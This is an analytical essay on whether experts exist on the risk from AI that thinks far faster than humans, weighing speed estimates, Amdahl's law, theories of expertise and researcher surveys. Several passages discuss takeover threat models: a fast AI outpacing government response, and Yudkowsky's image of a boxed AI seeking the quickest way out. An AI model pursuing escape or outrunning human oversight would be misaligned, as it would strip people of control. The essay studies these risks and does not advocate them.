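# Are there experts on the risk from AI that thinks much faster than humans?

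## What would it mean for an AI to think a million times faster than a human?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can. No law of nature limits such a system to the speed of a human brain. Some writers on AI therefore warn that it might think much faster than people, perhaps a million times faster, and that people could then neither follow what it did nor stop it. Others dismiss the warning as a confusion about how computers work. Both sides cite experts. Whether anyone is an expert on this depends on which question is being asked, because the claim about speed involves physics, chip design, the pace of laboratory work, a machine's aims and how quickly governments react.

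Thinking speed is how fast one system completes a chain of thought in which each step needs the result of the one before. It doesn't include how many copies of the system run at once. The fast-AI question is what would happen to people if human-level AI thought far faster than they do, and how likely catastrophe would be.

### Where the million comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the warning its best-known early form. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press), Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than ours. It gets from solving protein folding to working molecular machinery in about a week, which for that mind is some 19,500 years. In a blog post of the same year, *True Sources of Disagreement*, he based the factor of a million on the heat that neurons produce. A neuron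 gives off around a million times as much heat per operation as thermodynamics requires, so physics seems to allow a brain that runs a million times faster.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "speed superintelligence" to any system that does what a human mind does, only faster. He distinguished it from collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together, and quality superintelligence, a mind that can do things humans in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the hardware comparison behind the idea: digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons, and signals travel between them about two million times faster.

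Most people who have heard this claim probably heard it in the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* by the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016). Harris asked his audience to imagine an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He argued that because "electronic circuits function about a million times faster than biochemical ones", the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it.

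That conclusion doesn't follow, because one flip of a transistor is not a thought, or any known fraction of a thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from early 2024, estimates how fast language models ran on the Nvidia chips of the time. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second. Fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two matrices, the operation that makes up most of a language model's work, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,000 ticks, and a multiplication big enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model ran around 200 of these in sequence to produce one token (a word or part of a word), and could not start the next token until it had finished. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

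A whole brain is also much slower than its parts. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits of information per second, although the senses take in about a billion. People aren't much faster when they don't have to use their hands. A record-holding blindfold solver of the Rubik's cube spent about 5.5 of the 12.78 seconds just inspecting it. The number that matters is how many steps in a row each kind of mind needs for one thought, and a comparison of neurons with transistors leaves that out.

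Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since made a more careful version of the argument. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that each spike of a neuron takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to match. A transistor that switches a billion times a second is ten million times faster than a neuron that spikes 100 times a second, and dividing by 1,000 leaves a speed advantage of 10,000. They use this figure to show what physics permits. The assumption of 1,000 operations looks generous to the brain, but it is a guess, and they acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for how many transistors it takes to simulate whether a neuron fires.

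In the discussion under the clock-speed post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that hardware with a dedicated circuit for each of a model's 175 billion connections would run the model about a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one Nvidia H100. The post's author called this speculative and objected that light would take too long to cross a chip large enough for a brain-sized network. The engineer proposed linking many small chips instead, but thought nobody would pay for the speed because cameras and motors could never keep up with it.

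The million-fold figure is therefore a claim about how much faster than humans AI could eventually think, and as far as anyone can tell it is defensible. It is a poor forecast for the first human-level AI, which might be slow. Chess is a precedent from the same discussion. In 1997, a program on an ordinary computer needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the top human players to match them, and IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match Garry Kasparov.

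### What the factor does to time

Grant the million anyway. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the fast mind gets through a year of thought in about 32 seconds of ours. The same division gives the rest:

| Time outside | Time for a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19,000 years |

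Harris rounds the last figure up to 20,000 years, and adds that a six-month lead over a competitor would amount to 500,000 years.

The table also shows how long such an AI would wait for events in the outside world. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) quotes a passage by Bostrom and Yudkowsky about an uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain. Through its camera, the outside world seems to have slowed down a thousandfold. To a mind running a million times faster, a one-hour experiment would feel like 114 years, and a signal that crosses the Atlantic in 30 milliseconds would feel like it took more than eight hours. Waiting 72 hours for a laboratory to synthesise proteins to order would feel like 8,200 years.

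### How much sooner would the work be finished?

Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and that the remainder goes on things thought cannot hurry, such as growing cells, shipping parts or waiting for a committee. Now make the thinking *s* times faster. The thinking shrinks to *p*/*s* of the original time, the remainder stays at 1 − *p*, and the whole project speeds up by

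S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If nine months of a ten-month project are spent thinking, a millionfold speed-up cuts those nine months to 24 seconds. The other month still takes a month, so the project goes about ten times faster, which is the limit however large *s* is.

| Share of thought (p) | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
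| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999999 | 10 | 999 | 500,000 |

The alarming scenarios depend on the bottom row. To get even half the benefit of a millionfold speed-up, no more than a millionth of a project can be anything other than thought, which is about 32 seconds of a year's work at human speed.

Yudkowsky has the most developed case on the other side. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first and answers, mostly, time, by which he means the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had finished discovering electricity. He calls this "serial causal depth", and computers have an enormous amount of it. If humans had talked without pause for 150,000 years, one remark every five seconds, the conversation would have run to about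 10¹² remarks. A single processor of 2013 got through about 10¹⁴ operations, one after another, in a day. (A multiplication is a good deal simpler than a remark, as he admits.)

He also has evidence that thinking is usually what limits research. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, whereas nobody would leave a particle accelerator or a large telescope idle. Progress depends almost entirely on thinking in mathematics and on telescope time in astronomy. But if a laboratory's instruments are busy for eight hours a day, running them round the clock only triples their use. The nightly closures are good evidence that *p* is high at human speed, but they don't show whether it is 0.9 or 0.999, and at a millionfold speed-up those values change the result by a factor of a hundred.

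But the formula assumes that the project stays the same. A mind with a century to think between experiments probably wouldn't run the same ones as a human team. It could get more out of old data, simulate what it can, order a thousand tests at once and work on faster instruments. Yudkowsky imagines a high-speed civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, looking for the quickest way out. He grants that new instruments take a long time to build compared with rewriting a program, and that this delay might keep an AI's growth from becoming explosive. But he argues that some routes depend almost entirely on thought. His example is protein structure prediction, after which he expected molecular nanotechnology to follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of most known proteins, and the nanotechnology has not arrived. This is some evidence against his view,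 though there was no fast general AI to exploit the result.

Even he concluded in 2013 that raw hardware speed probably would not be a key continuing factor in an AI's growth, and he expected more from better algorithms. More recent forecasts of fast progress also imply speedups far below a million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI research labour will compress decades of development into years or months. Compressing ten years into one month is a speedup of 120, which requires a *p* of slightly over 0.99 in the formula. That would be hard to reach in biology, but perhaps not in software.

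### One fast mind or a million ordinary ones

Harris's 20,000 years of work in a week could also describe many researchers working in parallel at normal speed. A million of them do about 19,000 years of work in a week, and the world's millions of scientists already do more than that. But they can't finish in a week 19,000 years of work in which each result depends on the one before.

Adding minds helps when a task splits into independent pieces. *Superintelligence 5* gives an example where it helps little, looking up a fact on the internet: a person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also lose efficiency because their members have to communicate. In 1999 Kasparov beat a World Team of more than fifty thousand people, who chose their moves by vote, in a four-month chess game over the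 internet. (He was reading their discussion forum during the game, which makes the result less impressive.) Yudkowsky points out that AIs would lose less this way than people do, since one copy can transfer its skills directly to another. Yorick Wilks (2019), an AI researcher lecturing at Gresham College, treats speed as something that enough parallel hardware can always supply, and so finds it hard to connect speed with any gain in intelligence. That seems fair for recognising patterns, but extra processors don't speed up a long chain of dependent steps, because each step needs the result of the one before it.

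Today's systems have a modest advantage in speed and a large one in numbers. People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read it at around 240. A token is roughly three quarters of a word, so a large model that produces 100 tokens a second, an ordinary rate in 2026, writes some 30 times faster than a person talks and almost 20 times faster than a person reads. The fastest services, which run on specialised chips, pass 1,000 tokens a second, or about 300 times the rate of speech. A million times the rate of speech would be over three million tokens a second. Writing speed is also not quite the same as thinking speed. A model that works through 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers needs 100 seconds at the ordinary rate, sometimes for a question that a person answers in ten. The gap also varies widely with the task. The clock-speed post estimated that the 2024 models were about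 20 times faster than a human typist, and that computers were at least ten billion times faster than humans at multiplying 32-bit numbers.

Many AI agents working at once can look from outside like AI that thinks fast. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, described how AI agents working in parallel had ported it to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A port suits parallel work because different agents can translate different files at the same time, and the old program shows what the new one has to do. The short time therefore reflects how well the job could be divided much more than how fast each agent thinks.

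### Five questions in one

The question about fast AI is therefore five separate questions, and an expert on one may know nothing about another.

1. Can anyone build human-level AI?
2. How fast would it run? Physics appears to allow enormous factors, but the first such system might be no quicker than a person, and its makers might prefer a thousand copies to one very fast mind.
3. What would the speed let it do? This turns on *p*, on how far a clever planner could raise it, and on which fields matter for doing harm. Breaking into computers needs far less waiting than building a factory.
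4. What would it aim at? Speed settles nothing here. Yudkowsky himself says that a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities could turn out well or badly, depending on its goals. Harris fears that even a slight divergence between its goals and ours could destroy us.
5. Could people respond in time? Governments take weeks or months to react and individuals take seconds or minutes, so an AI could outrun the former long before it outran the latter. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. A tenfold speed-up, never mind a millionfold one, would have left a little over one.

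An estimate of the probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before. Someone who puts 70% on the dangerous answer at every step gets an overall probability of 17%, while someone who puts 90% on each gets 59%. Two people can therefore sound almost equally worried about each step and still disagree widely about the overall risk.

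## What makes someone an expert?

Someone who has spent twenty years thinking about all five of these questions could be an expert under some definitions, but under others nobody could be an expert on fast AI, however long they studied it.

### Goldman's definition

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposed the definition from which much of the later debate starts. It covers people who know things, as opposed to violinists or billiards players, and it has three parts:

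1. An expert in a domain has more true beliefs and/or fewer false beliefs about it than the vast majority of people.
2. An expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about it, however little other people know.
3. An expert has the skills to use this knowledge to find true answers to new questions in the domain.

Knowing more than other people isn't enough to make someone an expert, because other people may know next to nothing. Someone who avoids a few of the false beliefs that nearly everybody holds about a subject knows more than they do, but still isn't an expert. Most people have never asked how many sequential steps a thought takes, so an afternoon of reading about fast AI would put someone ahead of them. It's unclear how much more that person would need to know to be an expert, and Goldman admits that his threshold is very vague.

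David Coady, another philosopher, would drop the threshold. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* illustrates Coady's view with Emma, who belongs to a closed community whose leader pretends to heal people with spiritual powers. Emma has read an introductory medical textbook. Coady would call her the community's medical expert, because the others could learn from her. Grundmann, in *Experts*, keeps the threshold, because the best judge in a very ignorant group may still be wrong more often than right, and nobody should defer to such a person. Grundmann seems to have the better case on a possible catastrophe, because people who ask for an expert want someone who is likely to be right.

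The words "and/or" cause trouble too. Someone with no opinions about AI has no false ones, and so does better on that count than every researcher in the field. Croce's example is a herbalist who suspends judgement about an experimental cancer drug and therefore has fewer false beliefs about it than the oncologists who are testing it. Coady and Croce both drop the clause about false beliefs. (The herbalist fails Goldman's definition anyway, for want of a substantial body of truths.)

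A reputed expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not they are one. Grundmann points out that charlatans can be reputed experts without being competent, and that some geniuses go unrecognised. Prizes, professorships and invitations to speak are direct evidence only of reputation. How well they indicate expertise depends on whether the people who gave them could recognise it. Goldman lists several other signs that a novice can use, such as past predictions and conflicts of interest.

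Goldman also distinguishes primary from secondary questions. Primary questions are the ones that people who study a domain most want to answer, such as whether fast AI would lead to catastrophe. Secondary questions are about the evidence and arguments, and what prominent people in the field think of them. An expert in the strong sense knows a lot about both, while an expert in the weak sense knows a lot about only the secondary questions.

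Two people could read everything on fast AI and still disagree, one thinking catastrophe very likely and the other very unlikely. Both would be experts in the weak sense, but at least one would be badly wrong about the main question and so not an expert in the strong sense. Nobody can yet tell who is wrong, so on Goldman's definition there may already be an expert on the risk from fast AI who can't prove it. Goldman accepts this kind of result because he thinks expertise can exist where it is hard to detect.

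### Three rival definitions

In a later paper, which Croce quotes, Goldman defined experts as people who can help laypeople solve problems in a domain that the laypeople couldn't solve alone. Croce thinks this definition is both too strict and too loose. He argues that it would exclude an obvious expert, such as a chemist who makes important discoveries but avoids company and can't explain anything to anyone. It would also count a grandmother as an expert because she can teach her grandson how fish breathe, even though she has only a vague grasp of zoology. Public argument about AI has the same problem, since a gifted speaker can teach an audience a good deal and still get an important step wrong, as Harris did when he inferred the speed of thought from the speed of circuits.

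Croce would define experts by their ability to advance their field, which requires understanding it better than most people do, and habits such as curiosity, perseverance and open-mindedness. To argue that experts need understanding and not just true beliefs, he describes Denny, a ski instructor with a remarkable memory. Denny memorizes the answers to 10,000 physiology questions and secretly gives his brother 95 correct answers out of 100 in a licensing exam. He has thousands of true beliefs about physiology but understands none of it. This is a serious problem for any definition that only counts true beliefs. It is a much less serious problem for Goldman's 2001 definition, because Denny can't answer questions that aren't on the list.

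In a harder case from Grundmann, Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend, a world-famous mathematician, immediately answers any question he asks. Max can therefore give true answers to new questions. Goldman lets experts consult outside sources, so his account seems to include Max, and anyone else with a good enough chatbot. Grundmann concludes that experts must themselves have more evidence than most people and reason better from it, and must also be good enough at this in absolute terms.

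Grundmann also doubts that experts have to advance a field or even understand it. Mathematicians have helped biology and economics make enormous progress without becoming biologists or economists. Grundmann counts the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who saw the right answers to many hard problems without proofs, as an expert who lacked understanding. Other mathematicians could check Ramanujan's answers by looking for proofs, but if somebody had a similar gift for the future of AI, nobody could check it that way.

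Sociologists have approached the question by looking at experience. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish three levels of expertise in a specialist community. A newcomer has none. Someone with interactional expertise can hold an interesting conversation with the specialists, and someone with contributory expertise can add to their work. Harry Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. According to a review in American Scientist, he spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves and learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not do the experiments or work through the mathematics.

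Contributory expertise doesn't require a degree. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists had to decide what to do about the sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the local farmers knew a great deal about how the sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on the hills. They also had long experience of farming next to a nuclear plant, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans count the farmers as full contributory experts, who in some respects knew more than the scientists.

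Collins and Evans group scientists who comment outside their own specialism with the general public. On this view, a Nobel prize in physics gives someone no special standing on AI. They add that outsiders often become certain sooner than specialists do, because outsiders hear a simplified version of the dispute and miss the counter-arguments. That is a reason to be wary of very confident outsiders on either side of the argument about fast AI.

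Experience alone isn't enough, though. Collins and Evans point out that nobody becomes an expert at lying in bed by doing a lot of it, because anyone can do it at the first attempt. Drawing up an astrological chart does take skill, but they would still keep astrologers out of technical decisions. That means judging which fields count before judging who is good within a field, and they admit they have almost nothing to say about how to judge fields. This is a large gap for fast AI, because part of the dispute is whether the people who study the risk belong to a real field of knowledge or to something more like astrology.

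### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have studied when practice makes people's judgements better and when it only makes people more confident. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition works. In 2009 they published a joint account of when to trust a professional's intuition. They had expected to disagree about a lot and mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions:

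- The person works in a high-validity environment, which means that stable relationships connect the signs they can observe with what happens next.
- They have practised there for a long time, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, skill reliably improves a player's chances, but good players still lose many hands. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he made his predictions come true by spreading the disease.

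Some of the best evidence for skilled intuition comes from firefighters and nurses. In 1986 Klein and two colleagues studied how firefighting commanders make good decisions without time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, not two as the researchers had guessed. They imagined how it would play out, and changed or dropped it if it seemed likely to fail. They could do this because more than ten years of real and imagined fires had given them many patterns to recognise. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly rely on people's colleagues to say who is an expert, so the study is better evidence about how commanders decide than about how often they are right.

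The nurses' judgements are easier to check. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of signs from their answers. Some were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, and its researchers used the findings to create a training course.

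The evidence on the other side goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from success at college to violence and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. A review in 2000 covered 136 such comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and neither did better in 65.

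Inconsistency causes much of the error in expert judgment. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighted the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the clinicians' own weights the same way every time.

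The formulas were often wrong too, and Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that the clinicians were incompetent. People usually learn to spot strong signs when feedback is quick. When the signs are weak and noisy, people have trouble learning them and apply them inconsistently, while a formula can use them to gain a small but steady advantage.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how competent experts are because they had studied different kinds of work. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Experts did well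 when they judged things that stay the same, when the task was repeated and gave feedback, and when they could break the problem into parts and analyse it objectively. They did badly when judging human behaviour and other things that change.

The question of risk from fast AI does badly on nearly all of these criteria, though it can be broken into parts. It is about the behaviour of people and of machines that don't exist yet, it will come up at most a few times, and the feedback might come in the form of a disaster. It also resembles long-term political forecasting, where Kahneman and Klein judged validity to be close to zero.

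Confidence doesn't make up for a lack of feedback. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. Professionals are especially prone to this overconfidence when they know a lot about a related subject. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Similarly, someone who trains AI models gets quick feedback on whether a model works, and could easily mistake skill at that for skill at predicting how such models will affect the world in twenty years.

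All these conditions are about intuition, however. An astronomer predicts an eclipse by calculation rather than trained intuition, and she could be right about a kind of eclipse that nobody has seen before, because other observations have tested the theory she uses. That the fast-AI question doesn't meet the conditions is therefore a strong reason to distrust anyone's gut feeling about it, but a much weaker reason to distrust an argument whose steps other people can inspect. Statistical formulas don't help here, because they need similar past cases with known outcomes.

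### Four test cases

The definitions differ on who counts as an expert, even among people whose status seems clear. In the table below, the chess master judges which move is best, and the stock picker judges which shares will beat the market. The astrologer judges how the planets affect people's lives. The phrenologist has mastered and believes the theory that skull shape reveals personality, and uses it to judge people's personalities.

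| | Goldman, 2001 | Helping others | Croce | Collins and Evans | Kahneman and Klein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess master | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they find new ideas | Yes | Yes |
| Stock picker | No | No | No | Yes, as a practitioner | No |
| Astrologer | No | No | No | Yes, in a fringe field | No |
| Phrenologist | No | No | No | Yes, in a fringe field | No |

A chess master has 50,000 to 100,000 patterns in memory and finds out within hours whether a plan worked. Stock pickers fail for an unusual reason. If public information could show that a share was cheap, other investors would already have bought it and raised the price.

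Whether someone is an expert can depend on the subject. The stock picker may know better than almost anyone whether a company's products will sell. The astrologer is an expert on the rules of astrology, and a historian who knows that phrenology is false can be an expert on phrenology. Grundmann similarly treats Goldman's weak sense of "expert" as ordinary expertise in a narrower domain. An "expert on AI risk" could therefore mean an expert on the risk or an expert on what people have written about it.

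A false theory doesn't always disqualify its followers. Grundmann counts the ancient astronomer Ptolemy as an expert in his day, even though Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the universe. He says that Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, was never an expert. Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, whereas nobody has ever been able to judge personality competently from the skull. On this view, whether the people who use a theory of fast AI get the answers right matters more than whether every part of the theory is true.

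### The argument that nobody is an expert on fast AI

The sceptical argument is short:

1. Nobody can be an expert in a domain without either repeated feedback on their judgements there or a theory that has passed tests there.
2. The fast-AI question offers neither. Nobody has ever run a human-level AI far faster than people, and no tested theory predicts what would happen.
3. So nobody is an expert on the fast-AI question.

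The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks there are experts on this risk has to reject one of them. Whether they can reject the premise that expertise requires feedback or a tested theory depends on what they mean by an expert.

If expertise includes repeatedly performing better than other people, the premise that experts need feedback or a tested theory is close to true by definition. Nobody can show a repeatable skill at something that has never happened. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include such performance in their account, though they note that not every researcher does. Kahneman and Klein's conditions support the premise for intuition. The premise has to include a tested theory so that astronomers count as experts.

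On Goldman's strong definition, the premise is plausible as a claim about how people learn, but it isn't true by definition, because a belief can be true however a person came by it. Someone might get a few correct beliefs about fast AI by luck, but it would be hard to get a substantial body of them, and a method that keeps producing more, without something to correct their mistakes. The same goes for Grundmann's definition. Someone could have more evidence than most people and reason better from it, but without tests it would still be unclear whether they were good enough.

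The premise is false on the looser definitions of "expert". Someone who has mastered all the existing arguments is an expert in Goldman's weak sense, even without feedback from a single catastrophe. Croce speaks of giving true answers to disputed questions, but a generous reading might also count spotting a bad inference as progress. On that reading, whoever first explained why a transistor's speed is not the speed of a thought has met Croce's standard by helping others think more clearly about the subject. And if the people who work on AI risk form a genuine field, its active members have contributory expertise in Collins and Evans's sense. A defender of experts can therefore win the argument by choosing one of these definitions, but then "expert" no longer implies that the person is likely to be right about the danger.

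The other premise, that there is no feedback and no tested theory, looks true of the question as a whole, but it isn't true of all five of its parts. A chip engineer who predicts how long a multiplication will take can check the prediction the same afternoon, so some people are experts on how fast today's systems run. They have less basis for predicting the speed of a human-level AI, which nobody has designed. Biologists know how long cells take to grow, and that growth time limits what an AI could do by thinking alone. Researchers can test how present models behave, although nobody knows how much this reveals about the aims of a far more capable system. Predicting how governments would react is closest to the political forecasting that Kahneman and Klein consider hopeless.

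Expertise on one step does surprisingly little to settle disagreement about the overall estimate. Of the two people in the earlier example, one put 70% on each of the five steps and ended at 17%, and the other put 90% on each and ended at 59%. Suppose an engineer proves to both that the first human-level AI will be dangerously fast. With four steps left, their estimates rise to 24% and 66%, still about 42 percentage points apart, as before.

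Somebody also has to combine the answers from different fields. Collins and Evans argue that when two groups of specialists combine what they know, at least one group must be able to converse in the other's subject, an ability they call interactional expertise. Someone with this ability in chips, laboratory biology, computer security and government might therefore be more useful on the fast-AI question than a leading figure in any one of them. But combining the answers is a separate skill, and nobody has had feedback on doing it for a question like this.

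Even if both premises are true, some people may know far more about fast AI than others. Someone who understands why extra processors don't shorten a chain of dependent steps, and how much of a project must consist of thinking for faster thinking to matter, will avoid basic mistakes that newcomers make. That person may be worth consulting without being an expert, just as Emma's neighbours would do better to ask her than the faith healer, even though she isn't a doctor.

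## Who is called an expert on this, and why do they disagree?

People from at least eight professions speak as experts on fast AI. The question has five parts: building the AI, its speed, what the speed allows, its aims and the human response. People in each profession know something useful about only one or two of these parts.

Holden Karnofsky ran into a similar problem in 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He was trying to estimate when AI would become powerful enough to transform the world, and in *AI Timelines* he lists the disciplines the estimate required. Comparing AI models with human brains required neuroscience, and comparing them with animals required ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Estimating the cost of training a large model meant fitting curves to past costs. Growth economics and economic history helped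 in judging whether economic growth might become explosive, and philosophy and probability helped in making an estimate from very little information. He concluded that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert on the question, and that no field of experts is devoted to it. The question about fast AI requires even more disciplines, because it also involves computer security and how governments behave in a crisis, which his list doesn't cover.

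### What each group knows

| Group | Knows most about | What may bend its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Whether present methods could lead to human-level AI | They chose the field because they believed in it, and their standing depends on its success |
| Laboratory staff | The same, and how fast current systems run | Salaries, shares and loyalty to colleagues |
| AI safety researchers | What an AI might aim at | Worry drew many of them into the work, and their funding depends on the worry |
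| Economists | How bottlenecks limit the gains from faster thinking | Their examples are past technologies, which spread slowly |
| Neuroscientists | How fast brains think | The brain is their only working example of general intelligence |
| Philosophers | Whether the arguments hold together | A taste for extreme cases |
| Security specialists | How attackers break into computers, and how governments respond | Their experience is of human enemies |
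| Forecasters | How to turn patchy evidence into a probability | They earned their reputations on short-range questions |

Journalists most often ask machine-learning researchers, but Karnofsky objects to relying on them alone. He compares it to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. They have some relevant knowledge, but building a technology is a different activity from predicting its effects. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes the complaint more harshly in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), where he classes many sceptics as "wrong experts". He writes that someone who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. He also accuses AI researchers of a conflict of interest, since their careers and stock options depend on nobody impeding AI, and cites the tobacco companies that assured the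 public for years that cigarettes were safe.

Yampolskiy's complaint about the wrong kind of expertise is fair, but it applies to more people than he intends. He says sceptics reject the "scientific consensus" of the AI safety community. People who find the danger implausible seldom become AI safety researchers, so a consensus among these researchers is weak evidence. Their salaries also depend on the danger. He would also heavily discount anyone without formal training in the subject, including Yudkowsky, who did as much as anybody to start the field but never went to university.

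Money probably explains less of the disagreement than either side likes to think. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, calls this kind of explanation too glib. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he points out that many prominent people who worry about the risk have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people in almost everything.) Sceptics do have an incentive to get rich, but their incentive to stay alive is much stronger.

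The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for when people who are competent in one field pass judgement in another where they aren't. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then made claims for vitamin C that medical researchers rejected. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both, and success in their own field makes this hard for them to notice. Ballantyne also recognises that some questions span several fields, so anyone who answers them has to trespass. The question of risk from fast AI is one of these. A chip designer who gives an overall probability of catastrophe is trespassing on four of its five parts, and so is a diplomat, though on a different four.

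Scientists may disagree about what faster thinking would achieve because some sciences depend more on thought than others. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that a superintelligence could make discoveries without experiments where an accurate theory already exists. The inventors of public-key cryptography, for example, found something new by thinking about known ideas. Observation is still needed where the answer depends on accidents of history. Even a perfect theory of physics and an infinitely powerful computer would not reveal which molecules evolution happened to build people from. In the terms of Amdahl's law, thought makes up nearly all of a cryptographer's work but a much smaller share of a physician's, and each may assume that other fields are like their own.

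In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen suggested national security specialists, a group the debate had largely ignored. In *Who are the real AI experts?*, a column he excerpted on his blog Marginal Revolution, he pointed out that they deal with dangerous risks all the time and have studied how destructive acts spread through a society. He asked how many had resigned to warn the world about AI, and hadn't seen many do so. This is weak evidence about the risk, because officials would also have stayed in their jobs if they had never thought about fast AI, or if they were worried but thought they could do more good from inside.

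Cowen also argues, more convincingly, that people's views on AI mostly come from their priors, meaning what they already believed about the world, because they have nothing else to go on. His own are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has come through big technological upheavals before, that intelligence isn't the main thing that decides human affairs, and that intellectuals easily talk themselves into doom. He says many critics of AI believe more or less the opposite, and asks who the experts are on which set is more realistic. There is no obvious answer. A historian can count how many past upheavals ended in disaster, but can't say whether human-level AI is comparable to earlier technologies like the printing press.

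### What surveys of AI researchers add

A survey can show whether the views of famous experts are typical of their profession. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, the largest survey of its kind at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which eases the concern that people excited or frightened by AI might be more likely to reply.

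The date of 2047 depends heavily on the wording. Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with dates of 2061 and 2138. The same survey can therefore be cited to report that researchers expect human-level AI within a generation or that they expect it next century.

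The researchers' answers about catastrophe have a similar problem. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely the same outcome was specifically because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

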